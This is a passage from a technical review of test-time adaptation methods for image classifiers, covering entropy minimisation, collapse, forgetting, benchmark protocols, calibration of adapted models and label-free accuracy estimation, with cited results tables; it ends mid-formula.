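Batch statistics depend on which images arrive together. In the example with the feature that responds to cars, the feature might average 9 over a clear-weather batch full of cars. The value for a car would then normalise to 0 instead of 2, and 0 is the output for an average training image. Re-estimating the statistics would therefore remove the sign that a car is present, even though the weather has not changed.

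Very small batches also give poor estimates. In *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that ResNet-50's accuracy on images with the strongest Gaussian noise was 2.2% without adaptation and 0.1% when Tent adapted to one image at a time. Keeping the most recent images in a sliding window of 64 raised Tent's accuracy to 29.5%. This solution adds little overhead and is suitable if neighbouring images in the stream share the same shift and the window contains a reasonable mix of classes.

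The more thorough remedy is to use a network without batch normalisation. Group normalisation and layer normalisation compute the mean and standard deviation within a single image, so the other images in the batch don't affect them. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, recommend such networks for streams with mixed shifts, small batches or a changing class mix. Tent can still adjust $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in these networks.

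These networks are at a disadvantage when the shift is steady, because they have no stored statistics to correct. In tests by Schneider and colleagues, a ResNet-50 with group normalisation had a mean corruption error of 72.4%. This was better than the batch-normalised version without adaptation (76.7%) but much worse than that version with new statistics (62.2%). When the corruptions were in random order, the group-normalised network did better, with an error of 57.3% against 60.9%. Developers also have to choose the type of normalisation before training, so group normalisation does not help with a batch-normalised model that is already in use.

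### Collapse onto a few classes

Entropy minimisation can still fail with group or layer normalisation. Suppose the batch in the earlier example contains three foggy cars like car 2 instead of one. The average push on $\beta$ is then −0.06. As $\beta$ falls, the push from the wrong predictions grows and the push from the correct prediction for car 1 shrinks, until the model labels all five images "truck". These predictions satisfy the objective because their entropy is very low.

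Niu and colleagues observed the same thing in the 2023 study, using a ResNet-50 with group normalisation. Under strong Gaussian noise, the network gradually collapsed, predicting a single class for every image. The gradient (the direction and size of the update) suddenly grew large and then shrank to almost zero. At a medium noise level, the gradient stayed steady and the network did not collapse.

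One remedy is to skip the images most likely to cause bad updates. The 2022 paper by Niu and colleagues introduced a method called EATA, which applies two filters:

- **Uncertain predictions.** EATA skips images whose entropy exceeds $0.4 \ln C$, where $C$ is the number of classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes the limit is 2.76, about as uncertain as an even split over 16 classes. Below the limit, images with lower entropy get more weight. An image with an entropy of 0.5 counts about seven times as much as one with 2.5.
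- **Repetitive predictions.** EATA keeps a running average of the class probabilities it has learned from, and skips an image whose own probabilities are too similar to it.

On ImageNet images with the strongest Gaussian noise, Tent learned from all 50,000 images and had an error of 71.6%. With the first filter, the method learned from 26,694 images and the error fell to 65.7%. With both filters, it learned from 19,121 images and the error was 65.0%. Leaving out more than half of the images therefore reduced both error and computation.

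However, an entropy filter cannot remove confident errors. If a classifier labels the car in heavy fog "truck" with confidence 0.98, the image would pass the first filter and get a high weight.

The 2023 method by Niu and colleagues, SAR, keeps an entropy filter and adds protection against the harmful images that remain. The idea is to move the model to a flat region, where a bad update to the parameters changes the entropy only a little. Each step works as follows:

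1. Discard images above the entropy limit.
2. Estimate which small change to the adapted parameters, of length at most $\rho$, would raise the entropy of the remaining images most.
3. Compute the gradient at this worse point, and use it to update the original parameters.
4. If the running average of the entropy falls below a very low threshold, assume that the model has collapsed and restore the original parameters.

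The last step relies on a collapsed model's predictions having extremely high confidence. A later version, in *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), adds penalties on the features as well as the predictions.

Another approach changes the objective so that collapse no longer scores well. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) lists several alternatives to plain entropy, including mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If two images both get (0.9, 0.1), the two terms are equal and the mutual information is 0. If one gets (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), the average prediction is (0.5, 0.5) and the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. Maximising it rewards predictions that are individually certain but spread over the classes, which could reduce accuracy on images from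 a motorway where nearly every vehicle is a truck.

### Forgetting and accumulated errors

A model that has adapted to fog may soon have to work in clear air or snow. In *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) describe two dangers in long adaptation: forgetting, in which the model loses what it learned from its source data, and error accumulation, in which early mistakes lead to bad updates that cause more mistakes.

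In the EATA study, Tent adapted a model to one corruption type after another without resetting the model's weights. After the first three types, the model's accuracy dropped quickly on both clean and corrupted images, eventually to 0%.

EATA limits this drift with a penalty on changes to important parameters:

$$\text{loss} = \text{entropy of the selected images} + \lambda \sum_i \omega_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{o})^2,$$

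where $\theta_i$ is an adapted parameter, $\theta_i^{o}$ its original value, $\omega_i$ its importance and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. If one parameter has an importance of 4 and another 0.1, changing each by 0.5 adds 1.0 and 0.025 to the sum. The method estimates importance from about 500 or more unlabelled images like the training data. It labels them with the original model's predictions and measures how strongly each parameter affects the loss. Someone therefore has to collect ordinary images before the shift arrives, or pick them out of the stream with an out-of-distribution detector.

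Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, tackled both dangers with a method called CoTTA. It keeps two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. The teacher's predictions serve as labels for the student, and the teacher's weights $\theta'$ slowly follow the student's weights $\theta$:

$$\theta'_{t+1} = \alpha\,\theta'_t + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{t+1}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.999$, for example, a single bad update to the student moves the teacher only a thousandth as much. The teacher produces the system's answers. Tent's objective amounts to training a model on its own current predictions, so the main change from Tent is that the labels come from an average over many past versions of the model.

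When the original model has low confidence in an image, CoTTA's teacher averages its predictions over many randomly altered copies. At every step, CoTTA also resets a small random selection of the student's weights to their original values. If it reset 1% each time, about 63% of the weights would have been reset at least once after 100 steps. Wang and colleagues say this makes it possible to adapt all the weights, not only those in the normalisation layers.

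Averaging over altered copies may not be worth the computation. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) compared CoTTA using 32 copies with CoTTA using one. On long streams of corrupted images and artistic renditions, accuracy declined almost identically in both versions. On a third dataset, using one copy was 2% to 4% more accurate.

The survey by Maharana and colleagues sorts current methods for adapting to changing conditions into three families. Some change the training objective or restore weights, some restrict which parameters can be updated, and others add components such as a teacher or a small adapter network. CoTTA belongs to more than one family because it uses a teacher and restores weights.

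### A side task with known answers

Test-time training avoids using the model's own predictions as labels. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019) introduced it with a task that needs no manual labelling. A program rotates an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network predicts the angle. The network has shared early layers followed by two branches, one for the class and one for the angle.

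1. During training, the network learns both tasks on the source data.
2. When a test image arrives, the method makes randomly altered copies, rotates them and adjusts the shared layers to predict the angles better.
3. The class branch, which has not changed, predicts the class from the adjusted features.
4. The standard version then discards the adjustment, while the online version keeps it for the next image.

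The standard version starts afresh for every image, so errors cannot accumulate and the class mix does not matter, but it also learns nothing from earlier images. The method needs access to training because an ordinary classifier has no angle branch. It is also slow, and the EATA study's implementation made 20 update passes per image, compared with one for Tent.

The main assumption is that features that help predict the rotation angle also help predict the class. Wang and colleagues' Tent paper repeats a warning from the inventors of test-time training that the side task must be well defined in the new conditions and not too easy. Rotation is a poor choice for drones whose cameras point straight down, as in MDS-A, because a street seen from above has no natural upright position. The network might learn to predict the angle from shadows, which disappear in fog.

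Other side tasks may suit such images better. Xiao and Snoek describe methods that hide parts of an image and train the network to reconstruct them. This task works on images taken from any angle, but learning to reconstruct fog may not help a network recognise cars.

### Adapting CLIP and other frozen models

Some methods do not change the model's weights. One of them, DDA, uses a diffusion model to make each test image more like the source data before classifying it. The 2023 study by Niu and colleagues found that DDA did well on noise but less well on blur and weather. The diffusion model has to detect a corruption to remove it, so it also needs to generalise to the shift.

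Vision-language models such as CLIP offer more choices of what to adapt because they have no fixed list of classes. CLIP converts the image into features, does the same for texts such as "a photo of a car" and "a photo of a truck", and picks the text whose features are most similar to the image's. Developers can adapt three parts of this process.

Shamsi and colleagues adapted a transformer version of CLIP by updating its layer normalisation, as Tent would. These layers compute their statistics within each image, so there are no source statistics to replace, and only the scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$ change.

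**Prompts.** The words "a photo of a" enter the text network as lists of numbers, which a method can adjust while both networks stay fixed. Entropy can again serve as the objective, even with a single image. The method crops the image in several ways and adjusts the numbers to lower the entropy of the average prediction. If one crop gives (0.9, 0.1) and another gives (0.2, 0.8), the average is (0.55, 0.45), which has a high entropy of 0.688. Lowering it therefore pushes the crops' predictions to agree, though they can still agree on the wrong class.

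**Caches.** A cache stores the features of earlier test images that the model classified confidently, along with the predicted classes. Suppose a foggy image gets a raw score of 1.0 for car and 1.2 for truck. The cache contains a foggy "car" with a similarity of 0.9 to the new image and a foggy "truck" with a similarity of 0.4. Adding these similarities to the raw scores gives 1.9 for car and 1.6 for truck, so the prediction changes to car. This method requires no gradients, and emptying the cache undoes the adaptation. But a confident error in the cache will affect every similar image until the method removes it.

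Huang and colleagues found that CLIP loses much of its accuracy on ImageNet-C. Prompts and caches can only use the information that remains in CLIP's image features. If fog gives a car the same features as a truck, neither method can tell them apart. Changing the normalisation layers could in principle separate them, because it alters the image features.

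## How the test protocol changes adaptation results

Most of the published gains for Tent and similar methods come from lenient tests. In these tests, the model is given one type of corruption at a time, the images are shuffled, and each batch arrives only after the model has finished with the previous one. Changing any of these conditions can affect which method does best, and sometimes whether adaptation helps.

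### Resets and long streams

In an episodic test, researchers restore the original model before each new corruption, while in a continual test they let the model's adaptations build up. Episodic tests are easier to interpret, but they rely on knowing when conditions change, and a drone does not get that information when it flies into fog.

The usual continual test, from the CoTTA paper, runs through the 15 corruption types in a fixed order without resetting the model. According to Maharana and colleagues, each type lasts for 10,000 images on CIFAR-10-C and 5,000 on ImageNet-C before an abrupt switch to the next. Some papers repeat the sequence ten times, for a total of 1.5 million images on CIFAR-10-C.

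Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, built a harder test called Continually Changing Corruptions. One corruption blends gradually into the next over a very long stream, and the benchmark measures the accuracy at which a method eventually settles. All but one of the leading methods ended up less accurate than the original model, including some designed to prevent collapse.

Press and colleagues also tried a simple baseline that restores the original model at regular intervals. It matched or beat the previous best method on every benchmark they used. Since a reset discards everything the model has learned from the stream, this suggests that the methods gained little from adapting for longer. The baseline doesn't need to detect a change in conditions, but someone still has to choose the interval.

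Huang and colleagues later saw a similar collapse with TPT, a method that adjusts CLIP's text prompt and normally resets it after every image. The longer they waited between resets, the more accuracy fell. Without resets, accuracy was normal over the first 500 images, dropped below 10% within four blocks of 500, and ended at around 3%.

Long streams do not always cause collapse. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) ran Tent without resets on 256 consecutive batches of CIFAR-10-C images with six strong corruptions. Tent's accuracy on Gaussian noise was 74.4% the first time and 76.4% when the noise returned 160 batches later.

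This is fairly weak evidence of stability. The method that re-estimates the normalisation statistics carries nothing over between batches and scored exactly 72.46% on both blocks, so the second block probably contained the same images as the first. Tent may have improved partly because it had already adapted to those images. The stream was also short for a continual test.

Newer benchmarks vary how long each condition lasts and repeat earlier conditions. One of them, UniTTA, generates 36 kinds of stream, according to *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026). Regularly resetting the model may be a weaker baseline when conditions return, because a method could save what it learned in fog and reuse it, whereas a reset model has to start again.

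### Mixed corruptions and correlated classes

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*, tested several methods on three arrangements of ImageNet-C at the highest severity. Their own method, DualTTA, lowers the entropy of predictions that are probably right and raises it for those that are probably wrong. To tell them apart, it checks how each prediction responds to shuffled image patches and to small changes in feature statistics. These are the accuracies for a ResNet-50 with group normalisation:

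| Method | One corruption at a time | Changing class mix | Mixed corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.4% | 31.4% | 31.4% |
| Tent | 20.9% | 29.1% | 13.2% |
| SAR | 40.5% | 45.7% | 35.1% |
| EATA | 45.4% | 34.9% | 38.5% |
| DeYO | 33.8% | 41.5% | 39.3% |
| DualTTA | 41.8% | 38.9% | 38.9% |

The unadapted network classifies each image separately, so the order of the images cannot affect its predictions. EATA, SAR and DeYO each performed best in one of the three arrangements, and Tent performed worse than no adaptation in all three.

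I would not read much into gaps of a few points, though.

SAR and DeYO did better with a changing class mix than without one, although a changing mix is supposed to be harder. DeYO's accuracy in the first column ranged from 12.6% on motion blur to 66.3% on brightness, which suggests that it collapsed on some corruptions but not others. Nguyen and colleagues ran each experiment three times with the same random seed, so it is hard to tell how much a different seed would change their results.

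Many benchmarks control the class mix with a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to 1. The recipe is:

1. Choose a concentration $\delta$ above zero.
2. For each batch, draw one random number per class from a gamma distribution with shape $\delta$, and divide each number by their total. The results are the class shares.
3. Fill the batch with images in those proportions.

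A small $\delta$ gives most of the batch to one or two classes. With $C$ classes, the probability that two random draws from the same batch's class shares give the same class is

$$\frac{1+\delta}{1+C\delta}.$$

For 10 classes, this is 55% at $\delta = 0.1$, 18% at $\delta = 1$ and 11% at $\delta = 10$, close to the 10% of an even mix. For 1,000 classes, $\delta = 0.1$ gives only about 1%, so a value of $\delta$ is hard to interpret without the number of classes.

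Maharana and colleagues describe also using the same distribution to control how the conditions change. In that case, a small $\delta$ produces long stretches of one corruption, while a large $\delta$ produces rapid switching. A small $\delta$ therefore makes the sequence of conditions easier to handle, even though it makes the class mix harder.

Correlated classes can also help a method designed for them. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, most CLIP methods stayed close to unadapted CLIP and got worse as the correlation increased. StatA and MOON, which classify the images in a batch jointly, improved instead. When the images arrived one class at a time, StatA reached 53.5% and MOON reached 71.0%. A stream sorted by class exaggerates the correlation found in practice, such as when a drone over a car park sees many cars in a row, so these scores are weak evidence of performance on a more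 ordinary mix.

### Batch size and the number of updates

Guha Majumdar and Saha varied the batch size on six corruptions at two severities:

| Batch size | No adaptation | New statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 68.5% | 82.3% | 83.8% |
| 128 | 68.5% | 83.4% | 85.1% |
| 512 | 68.5% | 83.6% | 84.8% |

Larger batches give better estimates of the normalisation statistics but mean fewer updates. Tent makes one update per batch, so it makes 313 updates on 10,000 images at a batch size of 32 and 20 at 512. This may be why Tent's accuracy dipped slightly at the largest batch size. Guha Majumdar and Saha point out that confirming this would require varying the number of updates independently of batch size.

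### Choosing settings without labels

The learning rate determines how much each update changes the model. Developers usually choose it by comparing accuracies, which requires labels that a deployed system does not have. A developer who tries ten learning rates on the test set and reports the best result has used the test labels, even if the adaptation method does not.

*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) proposes choosing all adaptation settings on ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions and then keeping them fixed for tests on other datasets. It reports that the learning rate and the number of passes through the data strongly affected results for every model and method it studied. In its tests, updating only the scale and shift in batch normalisation worked best for convolutional networks, while updating all the weights worked best for vision transformers.

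Two benchmarks from 2023 address this problem. *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* applied the same search procedure to 13 methods on five datasets, which makes the comparison fairer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues introduced the other benchmark, TTAB, in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*. According to Sreeram and colleagues, TTAB goes beyond covariate shift, and the paper criticises both the methods' sensitivity to their settings and the way researchers select pretrained models.

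In later work on CLIP, Huang and colleagues found the same sensitivity in milder form. Accuracy differed by 5.3 points between the best and worst learning rates for TPT, and by 7.1 points for TPS, which adjusts the text features of each class. On their natural-shift datasets, the average gains over unadapted CLIP were only 2.7 points for TPT and 5.8 for TPS, so a poor learning rate could cancel a method's usual gain.

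A setting can also fail when it is used on a dataset with a different number of classes. In the study by Guha Majumdar and Saha, EATA's results differed from those of re-estimating the statistics alone by only 0.09 points on average. They attribute this to EATA's filters, which skip uncertain and repetitive predictions.

The filter for repetitive predictions is the likely cause. It skipped any image whose class probabilities had a cosine similarity above 0.05 to the running average. If that average is an even split over $C$ classes, the similarity is always at least $1/\sqrt{C}$, which is 0.32 for CIFAR-10's 10 classes. Nearly every image after the first batch would then be skipped. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the minimum is 0.03, so the same threshold lets some confident predictions through. The comparison is therefore probably not a fair test of EATA.

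### What an average over 75 conditions hides

For their main comparison, Guha Majumdar and Saha tested every combination of corruption type and severity in CIFAR-10-C separately. They used a fresh copy of the same network each time and batches of 200 images. Tent raised the average accuracy by 13.3 points, and the gain grew with severity:

| Severity | No adaptation | New statistics only | Tent |
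|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 81.3% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% |
| 4 | 67.6% | 83.4% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% |

The type of corruption mattered even more. Tent gained 28.0 points on noise, 15.4 on blur, 8.4 on digital corruptions and 5.1 on weather. Noise makes up three of the 15 types but contributed 42% of the total gain. A developer who only cares about weather can expect a gain closer to 5 points than to the overall average of 13.

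Tent did worse than no adaptation in six of the 75 combinations: brightness at severities 1 to 3, and fog, contrast and defocus blur at severity 1. The original network already classified at least 90% of these images correctly. Most of the results that barely changed were also for mild brightness, fog and contrast. By contrast, accuracy on the strongest impulse noise rose from 27.1% to 67.0%.

Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that entropy minimisation overshoots when predictions are already good, and that re-estimating the statistics is safer. Their results only partly support this. At the lowest brightness severity, Tent lost 1.14 points, but re-estimating the statistics alone lost 0.79, so most of the harm came from the statistics. A batch of 200 images gives a noisier estimate than the full training set, which is a disadvantage when there is little shift to correct. Re-estimating the statistics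 also accounted for most of the benefit, on average 12.2 of the 13.3 points.

Tent's small advantage on this network is probably real, because its average was higher at every severity. The paper treats the ranking of the three methods as unsettled because the confidence intervals for their average gains overlap. But those intervals mainly reflect differences between the conditions, and all three methods faced the same conditions. Comparing Tent directly with new statistics in each condition would be a better test.

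### When images keep arriving

Conventional tests let a slow method take as long as it needs. *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation*, by Motasem Alfarra and colleagues, replaced this with a stream that runs at the speed of the unadapted model. If a method takes $r$ times as long per batch, rounded up to a whole number, it can adapt to only one batch in $r$. A model still predicts the batches in between, using the latest adapted weights if the method has any. These are average error rates for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at the highest severity:

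| Method | Stream waits | Constant-speed stream |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| New statistics mixed with source statistics | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| SHOT | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| Tent | 57.3% | 61.6% |
| SAR | 56.2% | 63.4% |
| EATA | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| DDA | 64.4% | 82.0% |

SAR beat Tent and SHOT when the data stream paused for each method to finish, but lost to both when images arrived at a constant speed. SHOT tunes the feature layers so that each prediction is confident but the predictions as a whole are spread over the classes. DDA, which cleans each image with a diffusion model, was so slow that it lost its advantage at constant speed. EATA ranked first in both settings.

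Sreeram and colleagues object that this setup assumes a second model can fill the gaps without using extra resources. Rounding up also means that a method 1.1 times as slow as the stream gets the same penalty as one twice as slow. Their framework, Tempora, measures time in milliseconds and uses a single model. When the model finishes a batch, including any update, it processes the most recent batch to have arrived. It never returns to the batches it missed, which earn no credit.

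Suppose a batch arrives every 39.9 milliseconds and Tent needs 97.1. Tent finishes batch 1 after batches 2 and 3 have arrived, so it takes batch 3 and misses batch 2. It then takes batch 5, followed by batch 8. The score is the share of batches answered multiplied by the accuracy on those batches:

| Method | Time per batch (ms) | Batches answered | Accuracy on answered batches | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
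| No adaptation | 38.7 | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| AdaBN (new statistics only) | 41.1 | 97.2% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| Tent | 97.1 | 41.2% | 40.3% | 16.6% |
| ETA (EATA without its penalty on changes) | 97.7 | 41.0% | 45.6% | 18.7% |
| CMF | 160.1 | 25.1% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| SAR | 195.2 | 20.6% | 37.6% | 7.8% |

Whether Tent is worth using on a full-speed stream depends on what happens to the missed images. In the test by Alfarra and colleagues, which included predictions for every image, Tent had an accuracy of 38.4%, more than twice that of the unadapted model. In Tempora, it scored slightly below the unadapted model. Both tests used a ResNet-50, the same corruptions and batches of 64.

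Late answers are still worth something in many applications, such as sorting photographs on a phone. Tempora's second score therefore multiplies accuracy by

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{1 + d/(T-\lambda)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the normal response time (39.9 milliseconds), $d$ is the extra delay, and $T$ is the response time at which an answer loses half its value. Tent's extra delay is about 57 milliseconds, so $\kappa$ is 0.15 for $T = 50$ and 0.94 for $T = 1{,}000$. The table gives the published scores for $T = 50$ and estimates for the other two values, calculated from each method's average delay:

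| Method | No time penalty | $T = 50$ ms | $T = 200$ ms | $T = 1{,}000$ ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| AdaBN | 31.7% | 28.4% | 31.5% | 31.7% |
| Tent | 42.9% | 6.5% | 31.6% | 40.5% |
| ETA | 48.4% | 7.2% | 35.5% | 45.6% |
| CMF | 49.1% | 3.8% | 28.1% | 43.7% |

Sreeram and colleagues compared nine methods in 16 timing scenarios on each of the 15 corruptions, for a total of 240 timed comparisons. CMF had the best accuracy on ten corruptions without time limits but won only 29 of the timed comparisons. ETA won 103 of them, although it did not have the best accuracy on any corruption without time limits. The rankings with and without time limits were similar when batches arrived slowly. Their average correlation was 0.97 at a quarter of full speed, compared with −0.19 at full speed.

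For the third score, each method gets a fixed budget of extra computing time before the model is frozen. With a budget of one second, most methods that update weights fell to 0.1% accuracy after the freeze, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. Sreeram and colleagues call this harmful adaptation, but they trace it to normalisation statistics that had not yet settled. SHOT-IM, a variant of SHOT that kept the source statistics, stayed at 32.2%. A system that kept measuring new statistics after the freeze might avoid the collapse, using about a millisecond of computing time per batch.

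These timings are for one graphics card, and the rankings changed on other hardware. Tempora also starts timing only when a full batch has arrived. A single camera at 30 frames per second needs about two seconds to collect 64 images, far longer than any delay in the table.

### Different shifts favour different methods

Huang and colleagues compared more than 20 ways of adapting CLIP in a shared codebase. These are average accuracies for unadapted CLIP and four of the methods:

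| Method | What it adjusts | Natural shifts | Fine-grained classes | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | Nothing | 57.2% | 63.8% | 25.5% |
| TPS | Text features of each class | 63.0% | 65.2% | 27.4% |
| OnZeta | Predictions, using an estimate of the class mix | 59.9% | 69.4% | 29.4% |
| DeYO | Normalisation layers | 57.9% | 64.3% | 35.0% |
| R-TPT | Text prompt | 59.6% | 64.0% | 4.5% |

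The fine-grained datasets require distinguishing between similar classes, such as pet breeds or car models. Huang and colleagues suggest that methods that collect information across images do well on these datasets because they can learn what the unfamiliar classes look like. Corruptions change low-level image statistics, which normalisation layers can correct. R-TPT helped on natural shifts but lost nearly all accuracy on corruptions, which shows the risk of testing on only one kind of shift.

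The study also separates the effect of updating parameters from the effect of using more altered copies of each image. TPT and TPS make these copies and use only those with confident predictions. With a single update, adding more copies raised accuracy by 3.8 and 7.5 points, so a comparison between two methods can be misleading if one of them gets more copies. Making 20 updates instead of one raised TPT's accuracy by about 4 points and took 15 times as long.

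### Average accuracy and the worst group

An average can also hide losses within a single condition. Waterbirds is a dataset of land birds and water birds on land and water backgrounds. In the training images, the background usually matches the bird, so a classifier can learn to rely on it. Researchers divide the test images into four groups, one for each pairing of bird and background, and report the lowest accuracy among them. Nguyen and colleagues give these results:

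| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.81% | 62.90% |
| Tent | 83.63% | 54.99% |
| SAR | 82.91% | 53.59% |
| EATA | 80.65% | 52.18% |
| DeYO | 87.17% | 71.98% |
| DualTTA | 88.44% | 72.53% |

Tent raised average accuracy by 1.8 points, while worst-group accuracy fell by 7.9 points, from 62.90% to 54.99%. The worst group may have changed after adaptation, but every group started at 62.90% or higher, so the group that ended lowest lost at least 7.9 points.

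Entropy minimisation could cause this. If the model confidently labels a water bird on land as a land bird, an update that lowers entropy strengthens its reliance on the background. That raises accuracy in groups where the background matches the bird and lowers it in the others. DeYO and DualTTA shuffle image patches to find predictions that do not depend on the object's shape, and both improved worst-group accuracy as well as average accuracy.

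Tent does not always raise average accuracy on such data. On ColoredMNIST, where colour is the misleading cue, it lowered average accuracy from 63.5% to 56.5% and worst-group accuracy from 20.1% to 9.0%.

### What a score needs to state

Reporting the unadapted model's accuracy is essential, because published values for it can differ widely. For a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, Sreeram and colleagues report 18.2%. Nguyen and colleagues report 0.8% in one table and 32.1% in another, where the class mix changes. Image order should not affect a fixed network, so something else must differ. Tent's gain is about 25 points in the first paper and 38 or 11 points in the second, depending on the table.

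To make an adaptation score interpretable, a paper should state:

- the network, its type of normalisation, and its accuracy without adaptation on the same images
- the order, length and severity of the conditions, and when the model resets
- the class mix, including $\delta$ and the number of classes if the stream is correlated
- the batch size, the number of updates per batch, and the labelled images used to choose the settings
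- the hardware, the rate at which images arrive, and what happens to images the model misses
- the results for each condition and group, and how much they vary between random seeds

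## Detecting errors while the model is adapting

Methods like Tent raise the confidence on which most error monitors rely, so a monitor tuned before adaptation may fail after it.

### How an update changes the flags

Take again the classifier whose confidence is $1/(1+e^{-4|u|})$, where a positive $u$ means "car" and a negative one "truck". A monitor flags every prediction with a confidence below 0.75. Two foggy cars have $u = 0.5$ and $u = -0.2$. The table shows what happens if adaptation doubles every $u$, or lowers every $u$ by 0.3:

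| Image | Before adaptation | Every $u$ doubled | Every $u$ lowered by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | Car, 0.88 | Car, 0.98 | Car, 0.69 |
| Car B | Truck (wrong), 0.69 | Truck (wrong), 0.83 | Truck (wrong), 0.88 |

Before adaptation, the monitor flags only the error. Doubling raises the error's score above the threshold, so the monitor no longer flags it, but the ranking is unchanged and a new threshold of 0.9 would fix this. Lowering $u$ reverses the ranking, so the monitor flags the correct prediction and accepts the wrong one, and no threshold can correct this. Accuracy is 50% in all three columns, so a benchmark that reports only accuracy would not reveal either failure.

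### Measured changes in confidence

Adaptation can make calibration much worse even when the shift stays constant. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested Tent on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise. Calibration error rose steadily and had roughly tripled by the end of the stream because the model became overconfident.

Whether confidence is too high or too low during adaptation depends on the network. In *MIRA*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran Tent on ImageNet-C's strongest fog. A ResNet-34's confidence stayed above its accuracy throughout the stream, while an EfficientNet-B0's stayed below it. A correction that lowers all confidences would therefore help the ResNet and harm the EfficientNet.

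Adaptation can also improve calibration. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) reports that a version of EATA designed for calibration cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 7.5% to 3.3% and raised accuracy from 39.8% to 65.9%.

*The Illusion of Progress?* (2025) found that adaptation generally worsened CLIP's calibration, both for methods that reset the model for each image and for methods that carry changes over to the next. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) attributes most of the harm to predictions that adaptation made more certain. Moving the entropy of these predictions back towards that of unadapted CLIP gave the lowest calibration error, while correcting predictions that had become less certain had little effect.

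A low average calibration error can hide a large error at some confidence levels. In *Contrastive Test-Time Adaptation* (2022), a model adapted with SHOT had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.97% on the VisDA-C dataset, but the gap between confidence and accuracy reached 39% in its worst confidence bin.

These results all concern calibration. They show that old thresholds are unsafe, but not whether adapted models are worse at separating errors from correct predictions, as in the last column of the example. Measuring that would require an AUROC for error detection before and after adaptation on the same images, reported next to accuracy.

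### Recalibrating a moving model

Temperature scaling with a value fitted on source images does not keep up with a changing stream. In the tests by Nam and colleagues on CIFAR-100-C, its ECE averaged 13.8% when each stream had one corruption and 44.4% when the corruption kept changing. (Their ImageNet-C results are less reliable. Ten of the 12 temperature-scaling values are identical in the two kinds of stream, although the accuracies differ, which suggests a copying mistake.)

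The paper's own method, SICL, computes a new confidence for each image. It makes 20 variants by randomly changing the mean and spread of the first layer's features, which mostly affects style, such as colour and contrast. The confidence is the share of variants that keep the original prediction. SICL then lowers it if the prediction also stays the same under changes that destroy the content, since such a prediction probably doesn't depend on the object. On the changing CIFAR-100-C streams, SICL's average ECE was 5.5%.

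Kim and colleagues' method, MIRA, uses a similar check to decide which images the model should learn from. It adds random noise to the final layer's weights and reduces the influence of images whose predictions vary as a result. The network computes each image's features only once, so the check takes little computation. Like ensembles that share one set of features, the check can miss errors that come from the features.

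### Estimating accuracy without labels

An operator may also want to know how accurate the model is overall, for example to decide whether to keep using it. Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging unlabeled data to predict out-of-distribution performance*, use a threshold on confidence. They choose the threshold $t$ so that the share of labelled source images below it equals the source error rate:

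$$P_{\text{source}}(\text{confidence} < t) = \text{source error}, \qquad \text{estimated accuracy} = P_{\text{test}}(\text{confidence} \ge t).$$

If the source error is 10% and 35% of foggy images fall below $t$, the estimated accuracy is 65%. This assumes that the share of images below $t$ still matches the error rate after the shift. Entropy minimisation can easily break this assumption. If an update sharpens the predictions until only 15% of the images fall below $t$, the estimate rises to 85%, even if no predicted class has changed.

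Baek and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use several models instead. Across many models, accuracy on shifted images often follows a straight line when plotted against accuracy on source images:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{test accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{source accuracy}) + b,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal distribution. Finding $a$ and $b$ directly would require test labels. The method assumes that the rate at which pairs of models agree follows the same line, and this rate needs no labels. With $a = 1$ and $b = -0.8$, a model with 90% source accuracy has an estimated test accuracy of 68%. If fog leads all the models to the same wrong answer, they still agree and the estimate is too high.

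Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024), in *AETTA*, object that such methods need labelled source data, which may not be available during adaptation. AETTA compares the adapted model with ten copies of itself that have random parts switched off (dropout). Let $D$ be the average share of predictions on which a copy disagrees with the full model. The estimate is

$$\text{error} \approx \left(\frac{E}{E_{\max}}\right)^{-3} D,$$

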